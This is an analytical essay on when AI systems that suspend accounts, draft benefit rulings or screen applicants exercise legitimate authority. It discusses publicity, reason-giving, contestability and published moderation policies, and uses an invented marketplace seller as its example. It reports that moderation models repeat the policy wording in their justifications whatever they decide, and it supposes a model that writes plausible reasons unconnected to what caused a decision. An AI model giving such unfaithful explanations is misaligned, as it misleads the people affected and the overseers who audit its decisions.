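# Legitimacy conditions for AI agents that exercise authority over people

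## AI systems that decide about people, and what legitimacy means

For decades, institutions have used software to help them make decisions about people, and many now let AI systems make the decisions or write them up. Social networks use these systems to suspend accounts, state agencies use them to draft rulings on benefit claims, and lenders use them to turn down applicants. All of these are uses of authority over people, which is the power to make decisions that bind others or settle what they may have or do. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, the philosopher Seth Lazar uses the term "Automatic Authorities" for computational systems through which states and companies exercise power over us.

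Power is legitimate when its holder is entitled to exercise it. This is separate from whether people accept the power and whether its decisions are correct or fair, though writers on AI often treat these as the same question.

### Moderating, adjudicating and gatekeeping

Meta (2026), the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced in March that over the next few years it would use advanced AI systems for more of its moderation, which means deciding which posts stay up and who may keep an account. By June, large language models (programs trained on huge amounts of text to predict and produce language) had replaced human reviewers for about half of Meta's review requests, according to *Financial Times* reporting summarised in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026). For some kinds of violation, the company wants the models to handle at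 least 90% of requests by the end of the year. Meta told the newspaper that its models make 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and catch 10% more violations, but some employees warned that the shift was too fast and had too little oversight.

On 17 October 2026 Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, for about 90 minutes at the height of a national day of action. The organisers received two different explanations. At first, a Meta vice president said that the cause was an unusually rapid run of posts, shares or comments. A day later, he blamed "automated protections", which he said had acted wrongly after security systems detected an AI tool reading profiles and hashtags in bursts. Neither explanation indicates that a language model made the decision, and the automation may have been much simpler.

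Adjudicating means settling disputes and claims. Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) describes a tool that Google built for Nevada to help decide appeals over unemployment benefits. The hearings now take place by video call, and the tool compares each transcript with earlier cases and with state and federal law. It then drafts a ruling, which a human referee must sign. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reports officials' claim that a ruling takes five minutes with the tool and from ten minutes to several hours without AI. The referee's check adds another 10 to 30 minutes, so the simplest appeals could well take longer with the tool. The contract required the tool to be right nine times in ten, as judged by state workers.

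Nevada does not ask claimants for their consent, but the American Arbitration Association uses its "AI arbitrator" only if both parties opt in. The tool handles two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone, and a human arbitrator revises and authorises each outcome (AAA-ICDR, 2025). As of March 2026 it had not yet issued its first award, partly because both parties must opt in, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026).

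Gatekeeping covers decisions about who gets loans, jobs and benefits. Marie Noon, a former bank manager in Brighton, Michigan, was eligible for Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people with low incomes or disabilities. In 2025 the state denied her coverage because of an error with its benefits system, and it reversed the mistake only after months of pushback. Noon told Pradhan, Liss and Wells (2026), in *Deloitte-run systems denied Medicaid to disabled people*, that she had wanted to give up several times. Software that screens people for benefits is much older than the language models at Meta or in Nevada, but it has the same power over applicants.

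In each of these cases the institution holds the authority, and the model exercises it on the institution's behalf. Nevada's employment agency could still rule on appeals if it stopped using Google's tool, but the tool would have no power over anyone without the agency. So when a company blames its automated protections for a mistake, it may be explaining how the mistake happened, but it is still accountable for it.

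Legitimacy is harder to establish when an outside firm builds the system. COMPAS is a risk score that US judges have used when deciding whether to detain defendants before trial. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) argue that by adopting COMPAS, the state in effect gave its maker, Northpointe, some of the state's own influence over detention. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich disagrees that AI raises a new demand for justification here, because such systems were coercive before AI arrived. Stone and Mittelstadt reply that coercion is irrelevant. If the parties or the kind of power have changed, they argue, there is a new relation between people that somebody has to justify. Their reply seems stronger than his objection when the vendor makes real policy choices, but it has less force when the vendor only supplies a tool to the institution's specification.

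### How three kinds of system reach a decision

The oldest kind of system applies fixed rules. Officials or programmers write conditions into code (if income is above this limit, deny), and the same facts give the same result every time. In principle, a person can find out exactly which rule decided their case. In practice, it can be hard to get that answer or to find out whether the rule is lawful. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021) describes a Colorado benefits system that ran on more than 900 rules the state had never put out for public comment. Some of them contradicted Colorado law, for example by denying food stamps to people with past drug convictions. In Arkansas, an algorithm cut an amputee's home care because he had no "foot problems". Agency officials admitted in litigation that they did not know how the system worked, and the people who wrote it could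 not or would not explain it.

A second design replaces the written conditions with a statistical score. A model works out from past cases which features went together with fraud, or default, or rearrest, and then computes a number for each new case. The institution picks a threshold and acts on everyone whose number reaches it:

$$\text{act against the person if } s(x) \geq t$$

Here $x$ is the data the system has on the person, $s(x)$ is the score and $t$ is the threshold. A person who asks "Why me?" is now asking both why the score was so high and why the threshold is set where it is. The answer to the first question may be a combination of many features, none of them decisive and none of them a rule the person broke. As for the second, a higher $t$ spares more innocent people but lets more guilty ones through. Data can't settle how to trade one against the other, so the threshold is a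 policy even when it looks like a technical setting. Stone and Mittelstadt use the prediction of reoffending to show that reasonable people will disagree about this trade-off.

The institution gives a language model a written policy and the case file, and the model produces a decision, usually with reasons, by predicting one piece of a word after another. Nevada's tool adds a step called retrieval-augmented generation. Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* explains that the tool first searches a database of the state's unemployment law and earlier appeals, so that its answer draws on those texts as well as on the model's training. In tests, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law or missed documents in the file. The agency's director says his staff have fixed both problems.

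This third design answers in ordinary sentences, so it looks the friendliest to a person asking why. The model generates those sentences the same way it generates everything else, and they may not match what drove the output. The choice of model can matter too. *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Engel, 2026) reports an experiment that gave four leading language models versions of the trolley problem, in which one can sacrifice one life to save several. All four agreed when the choice was to pull a lever. When it was to push a man off a bridge, or to let one patient die to save five, Anthropic's Claude mostly declined and the other three mostly went ahead. Benefit appeals are not trolley problems, but two agencies with the same policy and the same file might still reach different rulings because they had bought different models, and a claimant could not tell this from the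 policy.

### An invented case: Ana's suspension

Real systems often mix these designs, as in this invented example. An AI agent (a system that takes actions as well as producing text) polices an online marketplace and suspends a seller called Ana. Her fraud score is 0.86, above the threshold of 0.80. Her file shows 14 refunds in 30 days and a delivery address shared with a banned account. The notice she receives mentions only a "suspicious refund pattern".

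Ana can go through her refunds and try to explain them, but she does not know that the address is in the file, so she has no chance to explain it. She also does not know that she has a score, or how close it was to the cutoff. Her score of 0.86 means an 86% chance of fraud only if the score is calibrated, so that about 86 of every 100 sellers with that score are fraudsters. Even then, about one in seven sellers with her score would be honest.

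### What legitimacy is not

Suppose that Ana is in fact running a refund scam, and that a former employee suspended her through a login nobody had cancelled, using the usual agent, file and threshold. He had no right to suspend her, even though the result was correct and any other seller with the same file would have got it too.

Stone and Mittelstadt make the same point with an example. If you are an excellent investor with your friend's interests at heart, and your friend is an impulsive spender, you would make better decisions about your friend's finances than your friend does, but that does not give you the right to make them. Stone and Mittelstadt follow Lazar in distinguishing who exercises power, how they exercise it and what they use it for. Accuracy and fairness concern how power is exercised, while legitimacy, on their account, concerns who exercises it. There can also be good reason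 to let an illegitimate authority exercise power, as when South Africa's apartheid government enforced the law against murder.

This position is contested. Some philosophers, including Joseph Raz, hold that power is legitimate if it achieves the right ends better than any feasible alternative. On that view, a decision-maker might be legitimate because it decides well enough. Calo and Citron make the related argument that legislatures delegate power to government agencies because of their expertise, so an agency that hands its decisions to software it does not understand gives up the reason it exists. Stone and Mittelstadt object that expertise only improves how an agency decides. The friend example is a strong objection to the idea that competence alone is enough. It is a weaker objection to Calo and Citron's argument, because the agencies they discuss already have power from a legislature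 and risk losing the grounds for it.

Companies that automate decisions tend to defend themselves by citing their accuracy. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content posted on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. Because that is a share of everything posted rather than of everything Meta removed, it doesn't show how many of the removals were mistakes, and a rate just under 0.1% would allow almost a hundred million wrongful removals for every hundred billion posts. Even an error rate of zero would show only that Meta applies its rules well, and would leave open what gives it the right to apply them.

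The difference between a sound result and a proper decision-maker has already come up in arbitration. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* discusses an apparently novel decision in Canada that set aside an arbitral award for overreliance on AI, and how anyone could detect such reliance when the award contains no glaring errors. This objection does not depend on the award being wrong, because people who agree to an arbitrator have agreed to that person's judgment.

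Fairness is also distinct from legitimacy. A marketplace could hold every seller to the threshold of 0.80 and make equally few mistakes with every group of sellers, and someone could still ask why it should score sellers at all. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan put that question first in their textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, where legitimacy concerns whether it is fair to deploy a system at all in a given setting, however it treats different groups. Stone and Mittelstadt agree that the question comes before fairness, but they object that the chapter answers it largely by looking at the system's accuracy and goals, which brings back "how" and "what".

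Public acceptance is the easiest of the three to measure and probably the least reliable guide. Social scientists often call an institution legitimate if people believe it is, but people believed in Enron and Volkswagen until the misconduct came out. Stone and Mittelstadt expect such mistakes to be more common with automated systems, because the systems look objective, companies keep their workings secret, and people stop questioning whatever they use every day. Behaviour that looks like respect for a legitimate procedure may also have another motive. In an experiment that Engel describes, participants paid a 30% tax on their earnings. The money went to charitable and other organisations on a list, and participants could buy a say in which ones. The more influence they had, the more honestly they paid. Most also expected, correctly, that other people would choose recipients they liked, and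 the researchers concluded that participants wanted the say in order to steer the money.

On Stone and Mittelstadt's account, better procedure cannot by itself make AI decisions legitimate. They count notice, transparency and the chance to contest a decision as matters of "how", which cannot give anyone a title to power. The former employee would not gain one by sending Ana a well-reasoned notice. But they accept that when a grant of power comes with conditions, a holder who breaks those conditions acts outside the grant, and therefore illegitimately. Most of the institutions above start with some kind of title. Nevada has a statute, and the marketplace has an agreement with its sellers, though how good a title the agreement is may depend on whether sellers have anywhere else to go. These institutions need to know how to keep their title when a machine acts for them. Three conditions are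 the main candidates, and the reasons for them lie in what those who hold power owe to the people under it.

Publicity requires that people can find out what rules an institution applies to them, who applies those rules, and whether the institution follows them. Reason-giving requires that a person learns the grounds for the institution's decision in their case. Contestability requires that a person can show that a decision was wrong and get the institution to reverse it.

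## Why power over people calls for public rules and reasons

People have long expected courts and government offices to publish their rules, give reasons and hear appeals. Philosophers disagree about what justifies these expectations, and the answer affects whom an institution must inform. If the aim is to keep power under public control, an institution might do enough by opening its files to a regulator, but it has to inform people directly if the aim is to let them defend themselves.

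### From power to explanation

Lazar argues that those who exercise power through computational systems must be able to explain how they do it. The argument goes like this:

1. New or stronger power over people threatens their liberty, their equality and their ability to govern themselves together.
2. To answer that threat, the powerful must use their power within proper limits ("procedural legitimacy") and must have the right to it ("proper authority").
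3. Neither condition holds unless reasonably competent members of the community can find out whether it holds.
4. They can find out only if the powerful can explain how they decide and who authorised them to.

Lazar uses "power" to mean one-way control, where A can shape B's prospects, options and beliefs, but B can't do the same to A. AI lets fewer people hold this power over more of other people's lives. For example, the head of Northpointe, which makes COMPAS, could influence bail decisions across many US jurisdictions at once by telling the company's engineers to prefer one definition of fairness to another.

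Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, explains why A's control over B is a threat even when A uses it well. B is less free because A could wrongfully interfere with B's choices. A also stands above B, so they are not equals. If A alone decides the terms on which B, C and D live together, the group is not governing itself. Even if A always decides wisely, B still depends on A continuing to do so.

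Limits on power give the people subject to it some control over those who hold it. Lazar wants such limits at every stage of a decision. Rules set in advance should confine the power to a defined purpose. While deciding, officials should follow public rules, apply them consistently, and let the person affected see the evidence and mount a defence. Afterwards, that person or the public's representatives should be able to challenge the decision and, ultimately, replace officials who abuse their position. Lazar treats proper authority as a separate requirement, met through authorisation by the community, usually through democratic institutions.

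The argument depends mostly on the requirement of publicity. A modest reason for this requirement is that people can't hold the powerful to a limit unless they can tell when it is crossed. Lazar also makes the stronger claim that if a state kept every rule in secret, its citizens would still not be its equals. He argues that equality between people depends partly on how they understand their relationship, so someone who can't tell whether others treat her as an equal doesn't have that relationship with them.

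Authorisation must also be public. Suppose a town uses a computer system to pick 1,000 litter constables at random, notifies only the people it picks, and keeps no record. One of them orders you to pick up litter you didn't drop. You can't tell her from an impostor, so Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give her authority over you.

The modest reason seems secure, but the stronger claim is doubtful. Lazar accepts that a person who wrongly believes others look down on her may still be their equal, and it would be odd if being unsure did more damage to her equality than being wrong. Most of the practical conclusions don't depend on the stronger claim, because the modest reason already requires that somebody outside the institution can check what it does. The stronger claim adds that ordinary citizens, not only auditors, must be able to check.

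An institution must be able to explain which rules its system applies, including any it changed to suit the software. Australia's "Robodebt" system sent thousands of welfare recipients debt notices, and a lawsuit revealed that it had averaged their incomes, which Lazar calls a rule it should not have applied. The institution must also be able to show what data it used and that it treats like cases alike, for instance by changing a person's race in the data and seeing whether the decision changes. It should know whether a trivial change in the data would have reversed the decision, and whether the engineers could just as well have picked an equally accurate model that decided the other way. In either case, a correct result was partly luck. The institution also needs an audit trail that names the people responsible and shows where their authority came from. None of this requires tracing every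 calculation inside the model.

Lazar thinks the powerful owe these explanations mainly to the political community, and only secondarily to the person they decided about. They must be able to explain any decision, or the system behind it, in terms that a reasonably competent citizen can follow, but they only have to do so when the community asks. Sometimes explaining it to the community's representatives is enough. For example, businesses would game a search engine if they knew exactly how it ranked them, so the search company could explain its ranking to a public body instead.

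### Democratic lawmaking and self-defence as grounds

The political theorists Beckman, Hultin Rosenberg and Jebari (2024) argue that a public agency exists to carry out what a democratic legislature decided, and that citizens need to be able to see that it does. The agency must therefore give reasons that connect its decision to the law and to the facts of the case, and the people affected must have access to those reasons. Abiri (2026) takes up this argument in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*.

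Statistical scores have a problem that disclosure can't solve. The police may fine a driver for breaking the speed limit, but not for owning a sports car, even if sports car owners speed more often. In Beckman and colleagues' view, a risk score is uncomfortably like a fine for owning the car, because it is based on what other people with similar records did. They would still accept such systems in a public institution that gives reasons for adopting them and keeps automated systems out of its appeals.

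Facts about a person are harder to separate from statistics about others than the example suggests. Ana's 14 refunds are a fact about her, but they count against her only because refunds and fraud tend to go together. The objection is more convincing against using her shared address, which may reflect only what someone else did.

*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2021) discusses IMPACT, a complex, proprietary model that Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009 to identify poorly performing teachers. The model fed into decisions about whom to fire, and teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to tell them why. The paper describes what they lacked as "informed self-advocacy", which means being able to put your interests to the people who decide, adjust your behaviour to their rules, and hold them to account for mistakes and unfairness. These abilities support each other, since planning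 around the rules is of little use if a mistake you can't correct may ruin the plan.

In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh borrows a test from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, under which a constraint on decision-makers counts as a right if it protects an important and widespread interest from a standing threat, does so better than the alternatives, and doesn't impose too great a burden. Vredenburgh argues that explanation passes this test in institutions that are hierarchical and that people can't realistically avoid, including private ones such as employers and platforms that remove workers automatically when their ratings fall.

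Such an institution owes each person a causal explanation of how inputs like hers affect the outcome and a normative explanation of why the outcome was appropriate under the rules. It must also provide experts, free of charge, to help her use these explanations. As *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) summarises the position, a simplified and somewhat inaccurate explanation can be good enough, but the standard is higher when the decision imposes a harm or concerns something the person is entitled to.

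### What Ana can demand

Ana's notice leaves out the shared address, her score and the threshold. If she makes her living on the marketplace, Vredenburgh's argument gives her a direct complaint. She can't correct a mistake about the address if she doesn't know the address is in her file, and it doesn't help her if only a regulator knows. If she only sells a few old clothes there and could easily sell them elsewhere, she may have no right to an explanation.

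Lazar's publicity argument might be satisfied if a regulator could examine the marketplace's rules, data and chain of responsibility, so it doesn't by itself entitle Ana to learn about the address. But his account of procedural legitimacy separately requires that people facing an adverse decision can see the evidence against them. Ana therefore has a claim to learn about the address, provided the marketplace is the kind of body that owes her due process.

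Beckman and colleagues write about public authorities, so their argument doesn't apply to the marketplace. But if a state agency suspended Ana's trading licence using the same system and notice, their verdict would be the harshest. They would object to the missing address, and they could still object if the agency disclosed everything, because the score compares Ana with other sellers.

Suppose Ana has found a better job and no longer cares why she lost her account. She can choose not to use the right Vredenburgh gives her. On Lazar's view, everyone else still has a complaint if nobody can check how the marketplace uses its power. Lazar calls the two arguments complementary, and an institution that wants to satisfy both has to open its system to public scrutiny and tell each person what counted against her.

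### Opacity, double standards and dependence on experts

The philosopher John Danaher has argued that rule by algorithm, or "algocracy", would be illegitimate because its decisions would be opaque. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) replies that opacity makes power illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of rulers' obligations to the public. Algorithms don't seem to have such obligations in the relevant sense, so the standards for human rulers apply to them with less force.

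The reply may be right about an imaginary state with no human rulers. It hardly applies to institutions that use AI today, because the agency or company holds the obligations. It is a stronger objection to Lazar's claim that secrecy by itself destroys equality. If opacity is wrong only when it leads to something else, a secretive institution that violates nobody's rights does nothing wrong. But outsiders couldn't tell that it violates nobody's rights, which is reason enough to require it to be open.

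Another objection is that critics of AI hold machines to a higher standard than people. Human officials often don't know why they decided as they did, and their explanations may be rationalisations. If machines must explain themselves for their decisions to be legitimate, then perhaps no human decision is legitimate either. Lazar, who cites John Zerilli and colleagues (2019) for this objection, answers that institutions explain a decision by stating which procedure the official followed, what evidence there was, what rationale the official offered, and whether similar cases came out the same way. They don't have to report what went on in the official's head. An institution can provide the same kinds of information about a machine's decision. Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* applies equally to opaque bureaucracies, and opens with the example of Kafka's *The Trial*.

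These replies answer the charge of inconsistency, but some critics doubt that explanations are worth demanding from anyone, or that they can be obtained. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, argues that the usual reasons for wanting explanations require something difficult, if not impossible, to extract from automated systems, and she recommends judging the systems by their outcomes. Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that in most cases people have no right to most kinds of explanation, even for a specific bureaucratic decision.

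Judging by outcomes works well in some cases. Patients sensibly take a drug that works for unknown reasons, and Lazar suggests this is because trials measure its effects, doctors have earned some trust, and doctors and patients want the same thing. A marketplace that suspends sellers meets none of these conditions well. It rarely finds out how a suspended seller would have behaved, and it may save money by not looking into complaints. Even if the figures for the whole system were excellent, Ana couldn't tell from them whether she was one of its few mistakes. The sceptics have a better case when little is at stake, or when an institution reverses its mistakes quickly whether or not the person understands them.

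Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, accepts that governments should explain themselves but thinks the usual explanations leave people dependent on someone else. For example, a child protection algorithm might flag a parent as high risk. The state might give her a counterfactual explanation, which states what change, such as moving house or entering treatment, would have led to a different decision. She has to trust that the explanation is right and can hardly refuse to make the change, so the state gains power over her private life. If the state instead discloses how the model works, she needs experts to interpret it, and they often work for the company that built the system and may not share her interests.

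Pamuk's example of transparency at its best is Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which published a great deal about its child welfare screening tool and invited outside evaluations. Researchers then disagreed about whether the tool discriminated by race, and no public process resolved the dispute.

Pamuk wants officials to give a "system-level justification", a public explanation of why they set up the system, what they told it to optimise, and who gains and loses from it. When the UK cancelled A-level exams because of Covid-19, the government used an algorithm to predict grades from each school's past results and each student's rank within the school. Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most. These students would have learned from a counterfactual explanation that they should work harder. But because the government had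 explained its aims, such as limiting grade inflation, people could trace the unequal results to particular choices. Protests followed, and two senior officials resigned.

Pamuk also uses this case against Lazar. The algorithm was properly authorised, followed rules and broke no discrimination law, so it met Lazar's criteria, yet the public rightly judged it unfair by political standards that no statute contained. The objection is weaker than it looks, because Lazar never says that legitimate power is always well used. He treats the justification of its goals as a further requirement, and he wants institutions to disclose the value judgements in their systems so that people can object to them, which is roughly what happened. Pamuk is more persuasive on the limits of individual explanations. A thousand sellers could each learn exactly why they lost their accounts without any of them finding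 out that the marketplace had set its threshold to save on staff. A public defence of the threshold could not replace those explanations, though, since it would not tell Ana about the address.

### Whether private platforms owe what states owe

The marketplace could object that all this applies to governments, and that it is a business whose terms Ana accepted. Lazar distinguishes three kinds of authorisation. A government acts in the public's name. An ordinary company acts by the public's leave, meaning the community merely allows it to have its market power. Other companies act on the public's behalf, doing what a public authority could have done instead. In his main example, copyright, governments give platforms immunity for hosting pirated material if they remove it promptly, so to be safe, platforms remove too much and in effect rewrite copyright law without anyone's permission.

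Lazar holds companies that act on the public's behalf to much the same standards as the state. A company that acts only with the public's permission still has to show that it has that permission, but the procedural standards may not apply to it. The standards a company must meet therefore depend largely on whether it governs, which in Lazar's later work means settling, implementing and enforcing the basic norms of an institution or community. Showing someone a targeted advertisement is influence rather than governing. A marketplace that decides what counts as fraud between buyers and sellers, and expels people for it, seems to govern.

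The marketplace still has several possible defences. One is that the stakes are lower than in government, and Lazar partly agrees, since losing a Google account is far less serious than conscription. But he also considers how much of people's lives a platform affects, how many people it affects, and how few people control it. A chief executive whose decision matters moderately to each of a hundred million users has a great deal of power.

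Lazar rejects the defense that unhappy sellers are free to leave a marketplace, because staying shows consent only if there is a reasonable alternative, and another badly governed marketplace isn't one. If a well-governed rival does exist, the bad marketplace's operator is claiming legitimacy from the rival's efforts without making any of its own. In any case, equals don't settle the rules they live under by giving each other "take it or leave it" terms. Regulation by a state isn't enough either, because many of the marketplace's users may live elsewhere and have no vote there.

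Like Stone and Mittelstadt, Lazar thinks careful procedure isn't enough. Facebook's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews moderation decisions, often decides reasonably and by impeccable procedures. But because Facebook set the board up unilaterally, he thinks it has no authority to govern. Abiri reaches a similar conclusion, even though he treats legitimacy as a matter of public recognition. He argues that good procedure can win acceptance for how a platform moderates speech but can't explain why that company should be making the rules.

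Jørgensen (2023), in *Just Governance and the Right to the Algorithmic City*, thinks Lazar is wrong to start by asking what gives a ruler the right to rule, a question that developed around states and their laws. She would instead start with the people under the power and ask what options they need to avoid oppression. Anyone who restricts those options, whether a legislature, a company or a family, would then have to justify doing so.

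Lazar and Jørgensen also disagree about how new the problem is. Lazar argues that law has to be public because it works by getting people to obey, whereas a platform can silently remove the option of disobeying. Jørgensen replies that law has always done this too. US women couldn't get credit in their own name until 1974, and the police didn't have to stop them from trying, because the option did not exist. She calls options like credit, marriage and public office "formally social" because they exist only if an institution provides them. General abilities like speech are much harder to block, online or off. Protesters in China held up blank sheets of paper, and their supporters online got past the censors by repeatedly posting the words for "good" and "yes".

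Ana's seller account is a formally social option. The marketplace created it and can remove it without threatening her, much as a state can revoke a licence. Whether Ana is owed reasons and a chance to challenge them therefore seems to depend less on whether an institution is public or private than on whether she can manage without what it controls. This is close to Vredenburgh's test, and it explains why a dominant marketplace owes her more than a small one with many competitors. Authorisation is harder to obtain. Jørgensen wants people to have appropriate influence over the rules that govern them, and a well-written notice gives Ana no influence over where the threshold is set. Lazar treats legitimacy as a matter of degree, so a platform that nobody elected can still become more legitimate by giving reasons.

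### Reasons found after the decision

Suppose the shared address pushed Ana's score over the threshold, and a language model then searched her file and wrote a notice about her refunds. Under the marketplace's policy, 14 refunds in 30 days is enough for suspension. The notice is true and the suspension complies with the policy, but the refunds did not cause the suspension.

Vredenburgh's right to explanation includes a causal explanation, and a notice that cites only the refunds doesn't provide one if the refunds made no difference to the decision. The right does not include the decision-maker's motives. *The Right to Explanation* distinguishes explanations of those motives from explanations of why the decision was appropriate. There is still some case for accepting the notice, because Ana did break the policy and judges may well reach a conclusion before they work out how to defend it.

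Lazar rejects what he calls "mere justification". It can show that an outcome was permissible, but not how the institution reached it or whether it had the authority to do so. It is also least useful when a decision is unjustified, because no sound justification exists, yet that is when people most need an explanation.

US administrative law takes a position between these two. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Supreme Court reviewed an order of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, that kept a company's managers from profiting on shares they had bought during its reorganisation. The Commission had relied on earlier court decisions that the Court found did not support the order. The Court refused to look for better grounds, holding that an agency's decision must be judged on the grounds the agency itself gave. The Commission then reconsidered the case and reached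 the same result on grounds of its own, which the Court upheld in 1947.

The Chenery rule concerns the reasons an agency gave when it acted, and courts don't normally investigate whether those were its real motives. But in 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census, because the evidence showed that the reason was contrived.

The rule doesn't bind private companies, but Ana would benefit if the marketplace adopted a similar one. If she proved that her refunds were innocent, the suspension would end, and the marketplace could not switch its reason to her address halfway through the appeal. But the address would still be in her file, so the same system might suspend her again the next day. The marketplace may also have left alone hundreds of sellers with 14 refunds, in which case the refund policy is not the rule it actually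 applies. And if the hidden cause were unlawful, such as a stand-in for ethnicity, a plausible notice about refunds would help conceal it.

The second half of the Chenery story suggests when a new reason is acceptable. The Commission decided the case again instead of just attaching better arguments to its old order. An employee of the marketplace could likewise set the score aside, apply the refund policy to Ana as the company applies it to everyone else, and be free to reinstate her. If she stayed suspended after that, the refunds would be the real reason. An employee or a model that only searches her file for something to support the suspension has not made a new decision. Without a new decision, the marketplace owes Ana a faithful reason, meaning one that matches what caused the system's output. She can't tell from the notice whether she has received one, so somebody has to test the model.

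## Publishing the rules the machine applies

Even a faithful reason would be of limited use to Ana if she didn't know the marketplace's rules. She might learn that the shared address led to her suspension, but not whether an address is supposed to count against a seller, or how much. She also needs the rules before any notice arrives, while she can still decide how to run her shop.

An institution needs to tell the public that it uses an AI system and who runs it, what policy the system applies, which instructions and thresholds turn that policy into decisions, and when any of this changed.

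### What people can do with each piece of information

Someone who knows that an AI system makes the decisions can infer that perhaps nobody has read her file. If she knows who supplies the system, she can look up its known faults. For example, a claimant in Nevada would have good reason to check the citations in her ruling if she knew that the state's tool had cited the wrong law in tests.

Publishing the rules lets people plan and lets others check the rules against the law. If the marketplace announced that it suspends sellers after 14 refunds in 30 days, Ana could withdraw a faulty product after the tenth refund. If Colorado had published its benefit rules, lawyers there could have seen that some were unlawful.

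A policy is often too vague for people to predict decisions from it. "We suspend accounts that appear fraudulent" could describe a fraud-score threshold of 0.60 or 0.95. Sellers need to know the threshold to ask how many honest traders the marketplace expects to suspend, and to argue that it should suspend fewer. Chance and Chang (2026) point out in *Policy Over Purpose* that OpenAI publishes its definitions of hate and harassment, and its moderation tool scores each post for both, but the public can't see the cutoff.

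With a dated history of the rules, Ana can check which one applied on the day she issued a refund. Outsiders can also compare a sudden rise in suspensions with whatever the marketplace changed that week. If a language model applies the rules, the history has to include the model's version, since a new version may produce different decisions under the same policy.

### How a language model can depart from the published policy

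An institution's published policy, the instructions it gives a language model, and the behaviour the model learned from examples in training can differ from one another. The institution could therefore publish its policy and instructions word for word and still give people a false picture of its decisions.

Chance and Chang looked for such differences in eight AI systems, four general-purpose and four designed for moderation. They used 300 social media posts, each containing one of three slurs that some members of the targeted groups have reclaimed as terms of pride or friendship. At least five annotators from the relevant community labelled each post. For LlamaGuard 3, one of the moderation systems, Meta publicly defines hate as content that demeans or dehumanises people for characteristics such as race. On a plain reading, this definition doesn't cover friendly use within the group, yet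 the system often flagged reclaimed uses, mostly as hate. Across all eight systems, agreement with the community's majority label ranged from slightly worse than chance to weak.

Changing the instructions helped some systems. Chance and Chang measured this with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of a system's positive answers that are right) with recall (the share of true cases that it finds):

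$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Google's ShieldGemma scored 0.45 at recognising reclaimed language, and 0.64 when told that such language is not a violation. The researchers attribute the gain to the model rating posts in general as less likely to break the rules, although the drop was twice as large for reclaimed posts as for derogatory ones. Definitions made two other models less accurate. The models also repeated the wording of the definitions in their justifications whichever way they decided, so a justification that repeats the policy is poor evidence that the model followed it. Several of these models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

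Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* and compared two ways of giving a model its policy. They collected 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky: 1,000 chosen at random, 1,000 that Bluesky had labelled as harmful, 1,000 similar posts that it had not labelled, and 1,000 from verified organisations. Two of the researchers labelled every post by hand, and a third settled disagreements. In the instruction-driven version, the model read Bluesky's written policy. In the example-driven version, it read ten posts that Bluesky had labelled for each kind of violation, plus ten acceptable posts. The examples were part of the model's input, so the experiment doesn't show what training on them would do.

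These are the results for the random posts, with the best-performing set of examples:

| System | Guidance | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | Instructions | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.5 | Examples | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 4 | Instructions | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 4 | Examples | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.6 | Instructions | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.6 | Examples | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.42 |
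| Bluesky's own system | n/a | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

GPT-5.6 found 88% of the harmful posts when it had examples and 58% when it had instructions, although the two methods had similar F1 scores. In both cases, most of the posts it flagged were harmless. If Bluesky switched from instructions to examples, its users would face much stricter moderation even though the published policy would be the same. The exact figures are uncertain because only about 27 of the random posts (2.7%) were harmful.

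Models that saw only the names and short descriptions of the prohibited categories flagged far too many posts, and adding detailed rules roughly halved the number. An institution that publishes only its list of categories therefore leaves out much of what determines its decisions. Bluesky does not publish the rules its human moderators follow, so Majumdar and colleagues had to use those of Hive, an outside service that automates some of Bluesky's labels.

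The choice of model mattered even when the policy was complete. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 usually agreed, but when they disagreed about whether a post was rude or acceptable, Gemma tended to cite the definition of rudeness and Qwen the exceptions to it. Two of the researchers judged which model had decided better in these cases, and they often disagreed too. Training could also outweigh instructions. Meta trained Llama Guard 4 on its own list of harms, and giving it Bluesky's policy raised its F1 only from 0.14 to 0.24. Llama 4, the general-purpose model it is based on, scored 0.44 with the same policy.

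An institution could narrow the gap by publishing how its system decides a fixed set of sample cases, and by rerunning them whenever it changes the model or the instructions. People could then compare the policy with actual decisions.

### Changes that nobody announces

Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) did something similar from the outside in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*. Every two weeks they asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 topics, and recorded which pages the models refused to repeat. A model that moderates users' posts could change in the same way, though removing a post is different from refusing to repeat an encyclopedia article.

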